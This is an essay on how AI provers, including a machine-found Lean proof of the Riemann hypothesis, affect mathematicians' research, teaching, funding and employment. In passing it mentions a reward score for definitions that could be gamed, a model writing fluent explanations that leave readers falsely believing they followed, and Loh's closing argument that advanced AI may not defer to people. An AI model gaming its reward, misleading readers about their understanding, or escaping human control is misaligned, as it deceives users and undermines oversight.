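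Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, predicts in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that AI will surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. At the end of his Fields Medal lecture, he predicted that AI would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. He told Understanding AI that people first insisted that machines that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that machines that could win contests would never do research.

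The pattern he describes is real, but it is weaker evidence about definitions than it seems. Contest problems and research proofs both have answers that somebody can check, so the criterion also predicts that machines would master them early. Klainerman, who calls the forecast irresponsible because of its effect on young people, presses this point. He argues that present systems improve by optimising a score, and asks what score could have led to the discovery of algebra or calculus.

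Bessis's own story offers a possible answer to Klainerman's objection. His definition proved its worth when it led to the proof of a conjecture, and a company could reward a model for definitions that make many theorems easier to prove or many formal proofs shorter. Lean could measure this in minutes, without a century's wait. Such a score would be easy to game, and it might favour concepts that suit machines over ones that people can use. Still, it makes the objection look more like an engineering problem than a permanent barrier.

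Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether AI can produce new mathematical ideas. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does it. Greg Burnham, who tests AI systems at the research group Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that the evidence is consistent both with AI hitting a ceiling on new ideas and with it continuing to progress past that point. In the spring, Bessis was confident that machines were far from building concepts. He also described a nightmare, which he did not expect in quite that form, of a company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and AI helped to prove it in November.

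Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields medallists, expects people to supply the new theories and AI the technical details. He also expects people to keep revising this division as AI improves. Mathematicians have done that before, when they stopped counting calculation as research. It works as long as some of the research is left for people to do, and Tsimerman doubts that any will be.

### Supervising and teaching

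AI has weakened the way supervisors train students, although supervision itself looks safe because no machine can certify that a student has become an independent mathematician. Supervisors usually start students on extensions of known work, which models can now often produce. Klainerman worries that students will obtain results without gaining the understanding the exercise was meant to give them. When Tsimerman studied under Peter Sarnak at Princeton, Sarnak gave him one very hard problem after another and was content when he came back after months with nothing, because he wanted Tsimerman to learn where the difficulties lay. A student whose model solves the problem in an hour doesn't learn this, and a supervisor can't easily tell from the finished paper. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he fears preparing them for a career that may not exist.

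Models already do some of the teaching that happens outside lectures. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, reports that far fewer students ask him for tutoring or come to office hours. He also reports that students do very well on homework and much worse in exams. Speakers at the International Congress similarly distinguished students who hand all their thinking to AI, and succeed at first but fail later, from those who accept that learning takes effort. Several expected universities to return to assessing students in person. That would give lecturers more work that only people in the room can do, but it would be examining and supervising, which have little to do with research.

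### A paper that takes 1,000 hours

The effect on a mathematician's time depends on which tasks remain after machines take over the exposed ones. As an invented example, suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours: 500 for calculation and proof search, 150 for reading, 100 for checking, 100 for writing, 50 for talks and explanations, and 100 for choosing the problem and finding the right definitions. The table shows what happens as machines take over these tasks without using any of the mathematician's time.

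| Tasks that machines do | Human hours left per paper | Papers per 1,000 human hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 |
| Calculation and proof search | 500 | 2 |
| Reading and checking as well | 250 | 4 |
| Writing and explaining as well | 100 | 10 |
| Everything | 0 | No limit from human time |

Even a perfect, instant prover would only double output at the first step, because the other 500 hours of work would remain. The gain would be smaller in practice. If proof search and calculation became ten times faster instead of instant, a paper would take 550 hours and output would rise by about 80 per cent. If the machine's proof also took an extra 200 hours to understand and check, a paper would take 750 hours and output would rise by only a third. This is one reason why a year of impressive machine proofs need not greatly increase a typical mathematician's output.

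The remaining tasks become more valuable as the others disappear. When a paper takes 1,000 hours, a mathematician who saves 10 hours by choosing problems well raises output by 1 per cent. When only the 100 hours of choosing and defining are left, saving the same 10 hours raises output by 11 per cent. Good judgement about problems and definitions then limits output, and the people who have it complement the machine, provided there is demand for the extra papers.

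Going from 500 automated hours to 900 makes each remaining hour of human work five times as productive, but automating the last 100 makes human work unnecessary. A mathematician who saw only the earlier steps would have good reason to think that AI was making people more important.

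## Is a proof that nobody understands a finished product?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to finish. Cotton cloth keeps its owner warm whether or not anybody understands the loom. Many mathematicians say that a proof is different because its purpose is to make people understand why something is true, so a machine that produces an unreadable proof has not finished the job. If they are right, the comparison with weavers fails, and mathematicians would have work left even after machines had proved every theorem worth proving.

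### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis is about the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, but mathematicians care about it largely because of what it implies about the prime numbers. A number near *x* has roughly a 1 in log *x* chance of being prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up those chances gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error grows hardly faster than the square root of *x*. In one precise form, the error stays below √*x* × log *x* / 8π for every *x* from 2,657 onwards, which allows an error of about 550 at one million. Alpöge and Claude also proved the *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for a family of related functions, which similarly limits the error in counting primes that follow a regular pattern, such as those that end in 7.

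*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide for people trying to read the code, divides the argument into three steps. The first puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Arbitrarily far out, there are stretches from some number *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2 (from 10,000 to a million, for example) where the sum up to *x* never exceeds *x* to a power barely above one half. The second step shows that a zero to the right of the centre line would eventually push the sums over that limit, so no such zero exists. The third is that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none on the left either.

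Almost all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. The proof uses long chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum up to a million, the chain has about a thousand links.

### How people checked it

Nobody had to read the code to learn that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked four things within a day. Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks each logical step, accepted the whole proof, as did several checkers that other people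 had written in different programming languages. There is a formal proof, relative to set theory, that two of those checkers can never accept a false proof.

Number theorists also ran the checks themselves. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled on the day of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, ran a second kernel over the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas on which the theorems depend, and described the run in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Any error would have had to go undetected by all of these programs.

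Another proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Of the two proofs, specialists could read only Masullo's and rely only on Alpöge's.

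### Two weeks of reading

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of the announcement, ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. First is a readable proof that a fluid without friction can break down with no outside force acting on it. Second is the same result for fluids with friction, where the strategy was clear but the proof still had to be written up properly, and last is the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

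Volunteers started a project to shrink the code. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the volunteers found the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Deleting unused code could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. One has about 300,000 lines and extensive notes for human readers, and the other has about 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer can compile the shorter edition in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server.

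Alpöge first said that the proof came to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that the figure was a joke and the real one was nearer 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Jay used the joke figure to estimate that the shortest edition would fill just under 1,300 pages. With the corrected figure, the same calculation gives about 310. The proof would probably be longer in ordinary mathematical prose, because the short edition packs more into each line, but a specialist could read a proof of even 1,300 pages.

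So far nobody has written that proof. Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide shows how the hypothesis follows from the upper limit on the sums, but that limit still depends on thirteen statements the guide doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves out the proof of the main arithmetic estimate. People therefore seem to understand the two easier steps well and the hard one only in outline. They are eager to learn more, and when the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, the audience was almost too big for the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

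### Answers and reasons

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Until AI separated them, the two came together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof provided an answer rather than a solution. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute, in explaining why it wanted a proof, said that a proof gives understanding as well as certainty.

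The best-known defence of this view is a 1994 essay by William Thurston, a Fields medallist who studied the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He argued that mathematicians exist "to advance human understanding of mathematics", not to produce theorems. Someone who understands the derivative, for instance, can think of it as a speed, the slope of a curve, a rule for manipulating formulas or what one sees on zooming in until the curve looks straight. No single definition conveys all these ways of thinking, and each helps with different problems.

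Thurston had learned this from his own career. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about *foliations*, ways of dividing a space into layers like the sheets in a stack of paper. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some were warning students that he was finishing it off. Thurston thought it still had open questions and blamed his own papers, which were hard for outsiders to follow and taught readers little about how he thought. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and a large community formed around that work. If one prolific person could drive mathematicians out of a field this way, hundreds of machine proofs could do so more easily.

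The essay was partly a reply to the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had the opposite complaint. Thurston had explained the ideas behind one of his major theorems long before complete proofs were available, and they had warned that such work could become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" because nobody could safely build on it. A proof certified by Lean would have completely resolved their concern.

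Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was wrong but still valuable, because its main idea became the basis of the computer proof a century later. To show that correctness isn't sufficient, Weatherall and Wolfson recall the philosopher Yehuda Rav's story of an oracle that can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while trying to prove things. The story only partly fits today's machines. The oracle answers only yes or no, whereas Alpöge and Claude's code contains a method, which is why others could shorten it and begin to explain it.

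### A number from nowhere

Venkatesh illustrates the difference between a correct argument and an understandable one with a contest problem that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved. The task is to find every pair of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the largest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* is the same for all large *n*. The only such pair is 1 and 1, for which both expressions always equal 2.

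AlphaProof's solution relies on the number *ab* + 1, which is 7 when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. The two expressions are then 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2. At *n* = 5 they are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. At *n* = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. This pattern repeats every six exponents, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant. A similar comparison rules out every pair except 1 and 1.

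The argument is correct, but a reader can't tell why anyone would think of *ab* + 1. Venkatesh reached the same number by replacing ordinary numbers with their remainders after division by a prime, a method number theorists use on many problems. Much of school algebra still works with those remainders, and a little of it shows that trouble arises when the prime divides *ab* + 1. A student who learns this solution can use the method on other problems. Venkatesh admits that a trained number theorist can easily go from one solution to the other, but a proof of 17 million lines could contain very many such unexplained choices.

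A concept that is good enough to think with may still need work before other people can use it. Venkatesh and his co-authors developed much of their theory of what they call hyperspherical varieties using only examples and expected properties. They added a definition with five axioms when they presented the theory to others. Venkatesh also recalls David Hilbert's remark that in geometry one must be able to say "table, chair, beer glass" in place of point, line and plane. The logic would survive the change, but Venkatesh points out that nobody would understand geometry written that way. He concludes that people make mathematics partly out of the language in which they explain it to each other, so being able to communicate it is part of the subject itself.

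### Gifts and commentaries

The number theorist Michael Harris, who wrote the Boston Review essay on computing and proof, describes mathematical understanding as something people give away. Ancient philosophers wondered how an arrow could reach its target, since it must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. Mathematicians eventually worked out how an infinite sum such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … can have a finite total, in this case 1. Harris calls that concept a belated gift to philosophy. Work on sums with no finite total led to set theory, and attempts to resolve its paradoxes led to the theory of computation, which Harris calls a gift to technology.

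In this gift economy, mathematicians pass on their reasons. Philosophers could use the theory of infinite sums because they could understand it, and logicians could develop set theory in ways its inventor had not foreseen. Someone who receives only a certificate that a theorem is true can apply it but can't adapt the idea behind it.

If machines leave the reasons obscure, people could work professionally on recovering them. Mark Kisin similarly pictures mathematicians as literary critics, who write about works they did not create. Rubinstein's guide already resembles a scholar's commentary on a difficult text. Critics still write about *Hamlet*, and mathematicians have likewise published more than two hundred proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders that Gauss first proved in 1796. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities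 give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they used to reserve for proofs of open problems.

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports a survey of 268 doctoral students and postdocs in which more than half said they would rather leave if research came to consist only of digesting AI proofs. Some also thought that AI would soon take over the digesting. One respondent compared a machine's proof to a sound bridge between two mountain peaks that anyone can cross, though people who have never touched the rock in the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. This is also Thurston's argument, and it suggests that commentary alone may not give people the understanding that comes from trying to prove things.

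### Machines that explain

Unreadable proofs may be a temporary problem. Volunteers could hardly shorten the Riemann proof, but five days after it appeared, Anthropic's researchers and Claude had rewritten it in less than 0.5 per cent of its original length. Rubinstein used three companies' models to write the guide. Both facts should worry anyone whose career depends on machines being poor at explaining.

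Machines may still improve more slowly at explaining than they did at proving, because no program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof. A model could write a fluent explanation that makes readers mistakenly think they followed the argument, and training it to do better would require reliable evidence of what readers learned.

Philosophers do not agree on what understanding is. Harris lists several recent accounts. One defines it as the ability to rebuild a proof's underlying plan, and another as a set of abilities that let someone reason successfully. On accounts like these, a model that can shorten, adapt and extend a proof arguably understands it, in which case the model understood the Riemann proof all along. Thurston's formula avoids this problem because it specifies *human* understanding. But that is a claim about what mathematics is for, and people who use mathematics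 for something else need not accept it.

The view that a proof is finished only when people understand it also does less for mathematicians' livelihoods than it seems to. On this view, people are indispensable as readers, but readers usually pay for what they read, or at least aren't paid to read it. The need for readers would protect paid work only if understanding a proof took so much time and training that someone had to do it professionally, or if other people needed an expert who had understood it.

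### Users who need only the truth

Many people who use a theorem have no interest in its proof. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him is the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilization. By that standard, the Riemann proof was finished when the checkers accepted it.

For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a quick way of deciding whether a number is prime, but its answers were guaranteed only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, it is enough to run a short test with every whole number up to 2(log *n*)². For a number *n* of twenty digits, that means at most about 4,240 tests. The guarantee now holds without any assumption, and a programmer can rely on it without opening any of Alpöge's files. Programmers already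 had other guaranteed methods, so the practical gain is small, but many theorems that began with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" stopped needing that assumption on the same day.

Mathematicians also use results that they don't understand. The classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof that fills thousands of journal pages. Hardly anyone has read all of it, but people in many fields cite it because they trust that some experts understand each part. If Lean had checked the proof, they would not need even that trust. A machine prover can also import a formal theorem into its next proof without human involvement.

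Understanding may therefore matter a great deal to mathematicians without mattering much to anyone else. Harris quotes the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who chose the career when he learned that he could earn a living by playing. Society used to get its theorems from people who enjoyed finding and understanding them, so it paid for the enjoyment along with the theorems. Thurston's essay was not meant to answer whether society would pay for the understanding separately.

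### If AI needs no help

In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich look for arguments that would hold even if machines surpassed people at everything in mathematics. They start from the Solved Axiom, that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together, and extend the assumption to explaining results and choosing questions. Kontorovich doesn't think the axiom is true now or will be in the foreseeable future, but he assumes it so that his conclusions won't depend on a forecast.

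Kontorovich argues that people capable of deep and extended thought lead richer lives, that studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop this ability, and that most people would rather study it with other people. If all three claims hold, some people will want to learn deep mathematics from human experts, so there will be paid work for experts and a reason to train new ones. The table applies the Solved Axiom to the main arguments for employing mathematicians.

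| Argument | If AI needs no human help |
|---|---|
| People's ideas improve the machine's proofs | Fails, by assumption |
| People choose better questions | Fails, since AI chooses better too |
| People explain proofs better | Fails, though students may still prefer a person |
| Mathematics has value only when people understand it | Survives, but gives no reason to pay them |
| Learning mathematics teaches people to think | Survives if other subjects don't teach it as well |
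| People must be able to judge what machines do | Survives, for as many people as society thinks it needs |

Koberda questions the weakest of Kontorovich's three assumptions. He asks why people would go through years of frustration in mathematics if machines had already explored every path in it and people could learn to think in some other way. Kontorovich cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to learn what it meant to demonstrate something. But Lincoln read six books of elementary geometry, so his example supports teaching proofs to students and offers very little support for doctorates in number theory.

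Koberda prefers to argue from self-government, on the grounds that people need to understand enough in important fields to judge what machines do in them, or they will lose track of what is happening in the world. This argument holds up better under the Solved Axiom because it is about who should be in control, not who is better at mathematics. However, it depends on society agreeing, and it leaves open how many mathematicians would be enough, which might be a few hundred.

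The two also discuss whether mathematics that exists only in computers is worth anything. Kontorovich compares it to thousands of moving stories that no one ever reads, and asks who would pay the electricity bill. He would add "in the Minds of Humans" to the title of Abraham Flexner's 1939 essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. Koberda points out that an AI system could use an unread theorem to develop a technology that benefits people, who would then have a good reason to pay the bill.

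In Kontorovich's argument, universities would hire the surviving experts for understanding a great deal of difficult mathematics and communicating it, and these experts, unlike today's research mathematicians, would no longer need to be the first to prove a theorem. A published paper would prove little about its author, since a machine could have written it, so candidates would have to explain a piece of mathematics aloud and answer searching questions. Kontorovich estimates that it takes three to five years to absorb a deep piece of mathematics, and three to five minutes of a job talk to see that somebody hasn't. Koberda worries that such talks would reward eloquent native speakers, and that a few powerful people would end up deciding what counts as good taste.

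Students would still have to do the hard work themselves. Kontorovich compares using AI for homework to driving a forklift into a gym to lift the weights. He is happy for people to use a forklift in a warehouse, and likewise to use AI on a hard open problem.

Kontorovich grants that governments, companies and donors might stop funding human research altogether, but still thinks mathematicians would be fine, because students would pay to learn from them. Koberda is less certain. He points out that universities could make the same bad decision at once, and mentions reports that the University of Chicago had considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT. If many departments closed over a couple of decades, there might be too few experts left to train the next ones.

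## If proofs become cheap, will anyone pay for mathematicians?

Most of the money that keeps mathematics departments open pays for things other than theorems, above all teaching. The effect of machine proofs on mathematicians therefore depends on more than how many additional theorems people want once theorems are cheap. Demand for theorems could grow while demand for mathematicians fell.

### How many more theorems?

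The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Call it *e* and suppose it is the same at every price. Suppose too that mathematicians' time is the only cost of a theorem, and that a machine multiplies their output per hour by *a*. Then:

```
price of a theorem:    1/a of what it was
theorems bought:       a^e times as many
hours per theorem:     1/a of what they were
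total hours of work:   a^e × 1/a = a^(e−1) times as many
```

If output per hour doubles and the elasticity of demand, *e*, is 0.5, people buy about 41 per cent more theorems, but total hours fall by about 29 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as many theorems and total hours rise by about 41 per cent. If *e* is 1, total hours stay the same, as when a foundation spends a fixed sum on theorems every year, whatever they cost.

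Nobody has measured *e* for theorems, which have no market price, but it is probably low in pure mathematics. When a friend was planning a start-up to sell AI for pure mathematics, literature search tools and interactive proof assistants were the only useful products Bessis could think of. He expected both to be hard to price and harder to sell, and could not see why investors were putting so much money into such a tiny market. Before the Riemann hypothesis had a proof, Michael Harris wrote in Boston Review that computers had already confirmed it well enough for every commercial purpose.

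Demand may be much more elastic for proofs that a chip or a program does what its designer intended. Computer scientists invented the forerunners of Lean for that kind of checking, which has usually cost too much for ordinary software. If it became cheap, companies might buy a lot of it. But they would want guarantees about their own products and have little use for most of what number theorists prove.

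### When the machine needs no hours

The formula gives an absurd answer if the machine keeps improving. With *e* at 1.5, it predicts that hours of work grow without limit as *a* grows, although a machine that does the whole job needs no mathematicians. The formula counts only the cost of human time, but computing also costs money, and the price of a paper can't fall below that cost. Near that floor, buyers have no reason to order many more papers, while the human hours in each paper keep shrinking, so total hours fall.

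The table shows this with invented numbers. A mathematician's hour costs $100, the computing for a paper costs $1,000, and a paper took 1,000 hours before there were machines. The last two columns give total hours of human work as a multiple of the original total.

| Human hours per paper | Cost of a paper | Total hours if *e* = 0.5 | Total hours if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, no machine | $100,000 | 1 | 1 |
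| 100 | $11,000 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 20 | $3,000 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| 1 | $1,100 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With the higher elasticity, work almost quadruples by the time each paper needs only 20 hours from a person, and then falls to zero. Work peaks when the remaining human time costs 1/(*e* − 1) times as much as the computing, or twice as much here. While demand was growing, mathematicians would see no sign of the coming fall, like the handloom weavers of the 1790s.

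Pay can also move in the opposite direction from employment. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks after computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost the easier part of their work and kept the part that needed expertise, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost the part that needed expertise, so more people could do the job and it paid less.

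Autor (2024) argues that expertise earns extra pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society* (2026) that society paid mathematicians because only a few highly trained people could solve certain very hard problems. Proof search is as necessary as before, but it is no longer scarce. Mathematicians' pay would then depend on whether few other people can do the work that remains, such as judging and explaining results.

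### Who pays now

Research mathematics is a small expense. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000. If each cost $200,000 a year with overheads, the total would be $1.6 billion a year. Harris estimates that Google spent more than a million dollars on AI every ten minutes in 2025, which would add up to $1.6 billion in about eleven days.

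Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, finds that few critics outside mathematics complain about its cost and that the worry comes mostly from public-spirited mathematicians. The profession's small size gives it some protection, because dismissing 8,000 people would save too little to balance a national budget. But a group that small can also lose its funding without the public noticing.

The money comes from several places, and each payer wants something different for it.

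| Who pays | What they mainly buy | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Students, and the departments that require them to take mathematics | Courses, examinations, degrees | AI tutors replace some teaching, or engineers stop needing the courses |
| Governments, through research grants | Postdocs, doctoral students, professors' summer pay | Funders ask why people should search for proofs |
| Private foundations and donors | Institutes, prizes, endowed professorships | Slowly, since many gifts can't be used for anything else |
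| Industry | Statistics, modelling, software, AI research | Fewer people do routine work, more work on AI itself |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Code-making and code-breaking, applied research | They buy machines as well as hiring people |

The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of mathematics research in the United States, spends about $250 million a year on the mathematical sciences. Divided among 8,000 people, that is about $31,000 each, much less than a salary. Grants can pay professors for part of the summer, since universities typically pay them for only nine months of the year, but much of the money supports postdocs and doctoral students. If governments lost interest in human proofs, people in temporary posts would suffer first. Some of that money was already disappearing for other reasons. According to Harris, cuts have eliminated 200 doctoral places at American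 universities this year.

In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that funding for mathematics and public interest in it will rise considerably, at least in the medium term, because mathematics suddenly matters more. He is right that nothing prevents universities from hiring and promoting people who fill gaps in understanding after a machine has proved a theorem, but the extra money need not go to mathematicians. A government that wanted more theorems in 2027 could get a great many by buying computing time.

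The profession also told outsiders for years that it wanted solutions. Gans (2026), another economist, replies in *The Mathematicians are struggling* to mathematicians who regretted how OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes. He points out that people who valued the search more than the answer could have used the million-dollar prize to pay researchers to work, instead of offering it for a solution.

Mathematics could also come to be funded like the humanities. Oberbrunner (2026) makes this guess as an amateur in *What Is the Future of Mathematics?*, and notes that the federal share of spending on humanities research at American universities shrank by 61 per cent between 2011 and 2023, compared with 11 per cent in science and engineering. That decline makes Mark Kisin's comparison between mathematicians and literary critics less comforting.

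*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) gives reasons to expect more stability. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts specifically for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't spend that money on anything else. Teaching institutions change slowly. And people who leave universities with a mathematics doctorate have had excellent job prospects because of their analytical skills. But endowments probably best protect senior professors at rich universities. Slow change gives people time to adapt but doesn't guarantee them a job, and employers can now buy some analytical skills from AI companies.

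### Calculus for engineers

In *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, Jeremy Avigad, who directs a federally funded institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, asks why academic mathematicians have jobs at all. One reason is that some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it. He thinks the more substantial reason is *service teaching*, the courses that departments give to students of engineering, business, computer science and other subjects.

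Rough figures support his claim. Four-year colleges and universities in the United States have about two million enrolments in mathematics courses each autumn, and they award about 26,000 bachelor's degrees in mathematics and statistics a year. If those students took two mathematics courses each autumn for four years, they would account for about 208,000 enrolments, roughly a tenth of the total. Students from other departments account for nearly all the rest. If universities credited just $500 of their income to each enrolment, one autumn's teaching would be worth $1 billion, four times what the National Science Foundation spends on the mathematical sciences in a year.

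This teaching also pays for research, because professors teach less than they would if they did no research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department has to give 240 courses a year. Lecturers who do no research might teach eight each, so the department would need 30 of them. Professors who spend half their time on research might teach three each, so it would need 80. The extra 50 posts exist because the university wants research and is willing to pay for it with teaching income. If the department lost a quarter of its courses, it could no longer justify 20 of its professors, even if their research were as good as ever. The university could also keep every course and slowly replace professors with lecturers.

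In *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Brett Wick argues that teaching is where the average mathematician is most vulnerable. He says most tenured professors produce modest results in specialised fields, teach calculus and linear algebra, and sit on committees, and that AI can help with all of these. He expects the case for funding a significant part of today's posts to weaken over the next fifteen years. A small group who choose important problems would do better than before, and so might people who teach mathematical judgement instead of procedures. He thinks posts will shrink significantly for those in between, who publish solid papers and teach service courses.

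Wick worries that AI tutors will take over teaching, while Avigad worries that other departments will stop wanting mathematics courses. Students can already have AI do the homework that lecturers have set for decades. Avigad is not satisfied with moving assessment into supervised exams, because that deprives students of tools they will use at work. In his view, engineers who don't learn to solve problems with AI are not being trained as engineers, so engineering departments would stop sending students to courses that ignore it. He does not expect demand for these courses to disappear suddenly, but thinks it would be hard to recover once lost.

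Wick thinks that online teaching like Khan Academy's is already disrupting lecturers' work and that the next generation of tools is considerably more capable, but he gives no enrolment figures to show that students are leaving. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that universities still teach in person, even though students have long had excellent textbooks and online lectures, and more recently AI tutors. They think universities don't simply choose the cheapest way to deliver information.

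Recorded lectures are an imperfect guide to what AI tutors will do, because a recording can't answer a student's question or explain a mistake. An administrator short of money might therefore try using AI tutors and fewer lecturers. Even if students still preferred human lecturers, Avigad's fear could come true, because an engineering department could drop a calculus requirement no matter how much better people taught calculus than machines did.

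### Work for AI companies

The companies that build the provers now hire mathematicians, including Alpöge at Anthropic and Eldan at OpenAI. Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* tells the story of a number theorist who spent about thirty years in academic research, supervised 35 doctoral students, and now works for the start-up Axiom. Such posts go to a few people, often well-known ones, and much more of the work seems to be paid by the hour.

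In late January Handshake AI wrote to professors in Harris's department, looking for senior researchers in fields such as number theory and topology to help train a model to read, interpret and summarise scientific papers. It offered $185 to $400 an hour for about ten hours a week until the end of February, with a likely extension. Someone who did this for 48 weeks would earn $88,800 to $192,000, as much as many professors earn in a year of full-time work.

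Harris calls the offer a textbook case of *alienated labour*, Karl Marx's term for work whose product belongs to somebody else and whose purpose the worker doesn't control. Handshake's client would own the results, and the mathematicians presumably wouldn't learn who the client was. Harris compares them to people who tag images or filter videos for AI companies, often through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where some have earned less than $2 an hour. Mathematicians would earn a hundred to two hundred times as much, but he thinks their relation to the product would be the same. He contrasts this with research, which mathematicians do because they like it and whose results they give away.

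Harris also suspects that such work contributed, without acknowledgment, to some of the companies' successes. In March Google DeepMind presented a proof by its system Aletheia as completely autonomous. The company keeps the details of the system's training secret, and he asks how much of its ability came from unnamed paid experts.

The description seems accurate, but it doesn't show that mathematicians would be wrong to accept the work. Plenty of ordinary academic work, such as marking several hundred calculus scripts, also has little of the freedom that Harris values, and it pays much less. The objection is stronger for people with no other income. A tenured professor can spend ten hours a week on the work and still do research, as a farmer's family might once have woven a little cloth in winter. A postdoc who depended on it would be more like the weavers who worked only for merchants, since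 the merchants could cut their rate from one piece to the next.

It is also hard to build a career on correcting AI models, because the work reduces the need for itself. Companies pay experts only where a model still makes mistakes they care about. Wick guesses that AI laboratories will need mathematicians to find weaknesses in their systems for another five to ten years. Surge AI, another company that recruits experts, promised on its home page to hire great minds to train AI to explore the Riemann hypothesis. That promise was out of date ten months after Harris's department received its email.

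### Loh's control points

Loh thinks AI will create more skilled jobs than people can fill. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), he replies to Cowen and Gans, and to other critics who had told mathematicians to adapt and give up control. He takes as an axiom that humans should help humanity flourish, and observes that no species has ever let a much less capable one decide its future. The nearest thing to an exception he mentions is a baby's control over its mother, an example from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He concludes that people can't count on advanced AI to defer to them and will have to keep control themselves.

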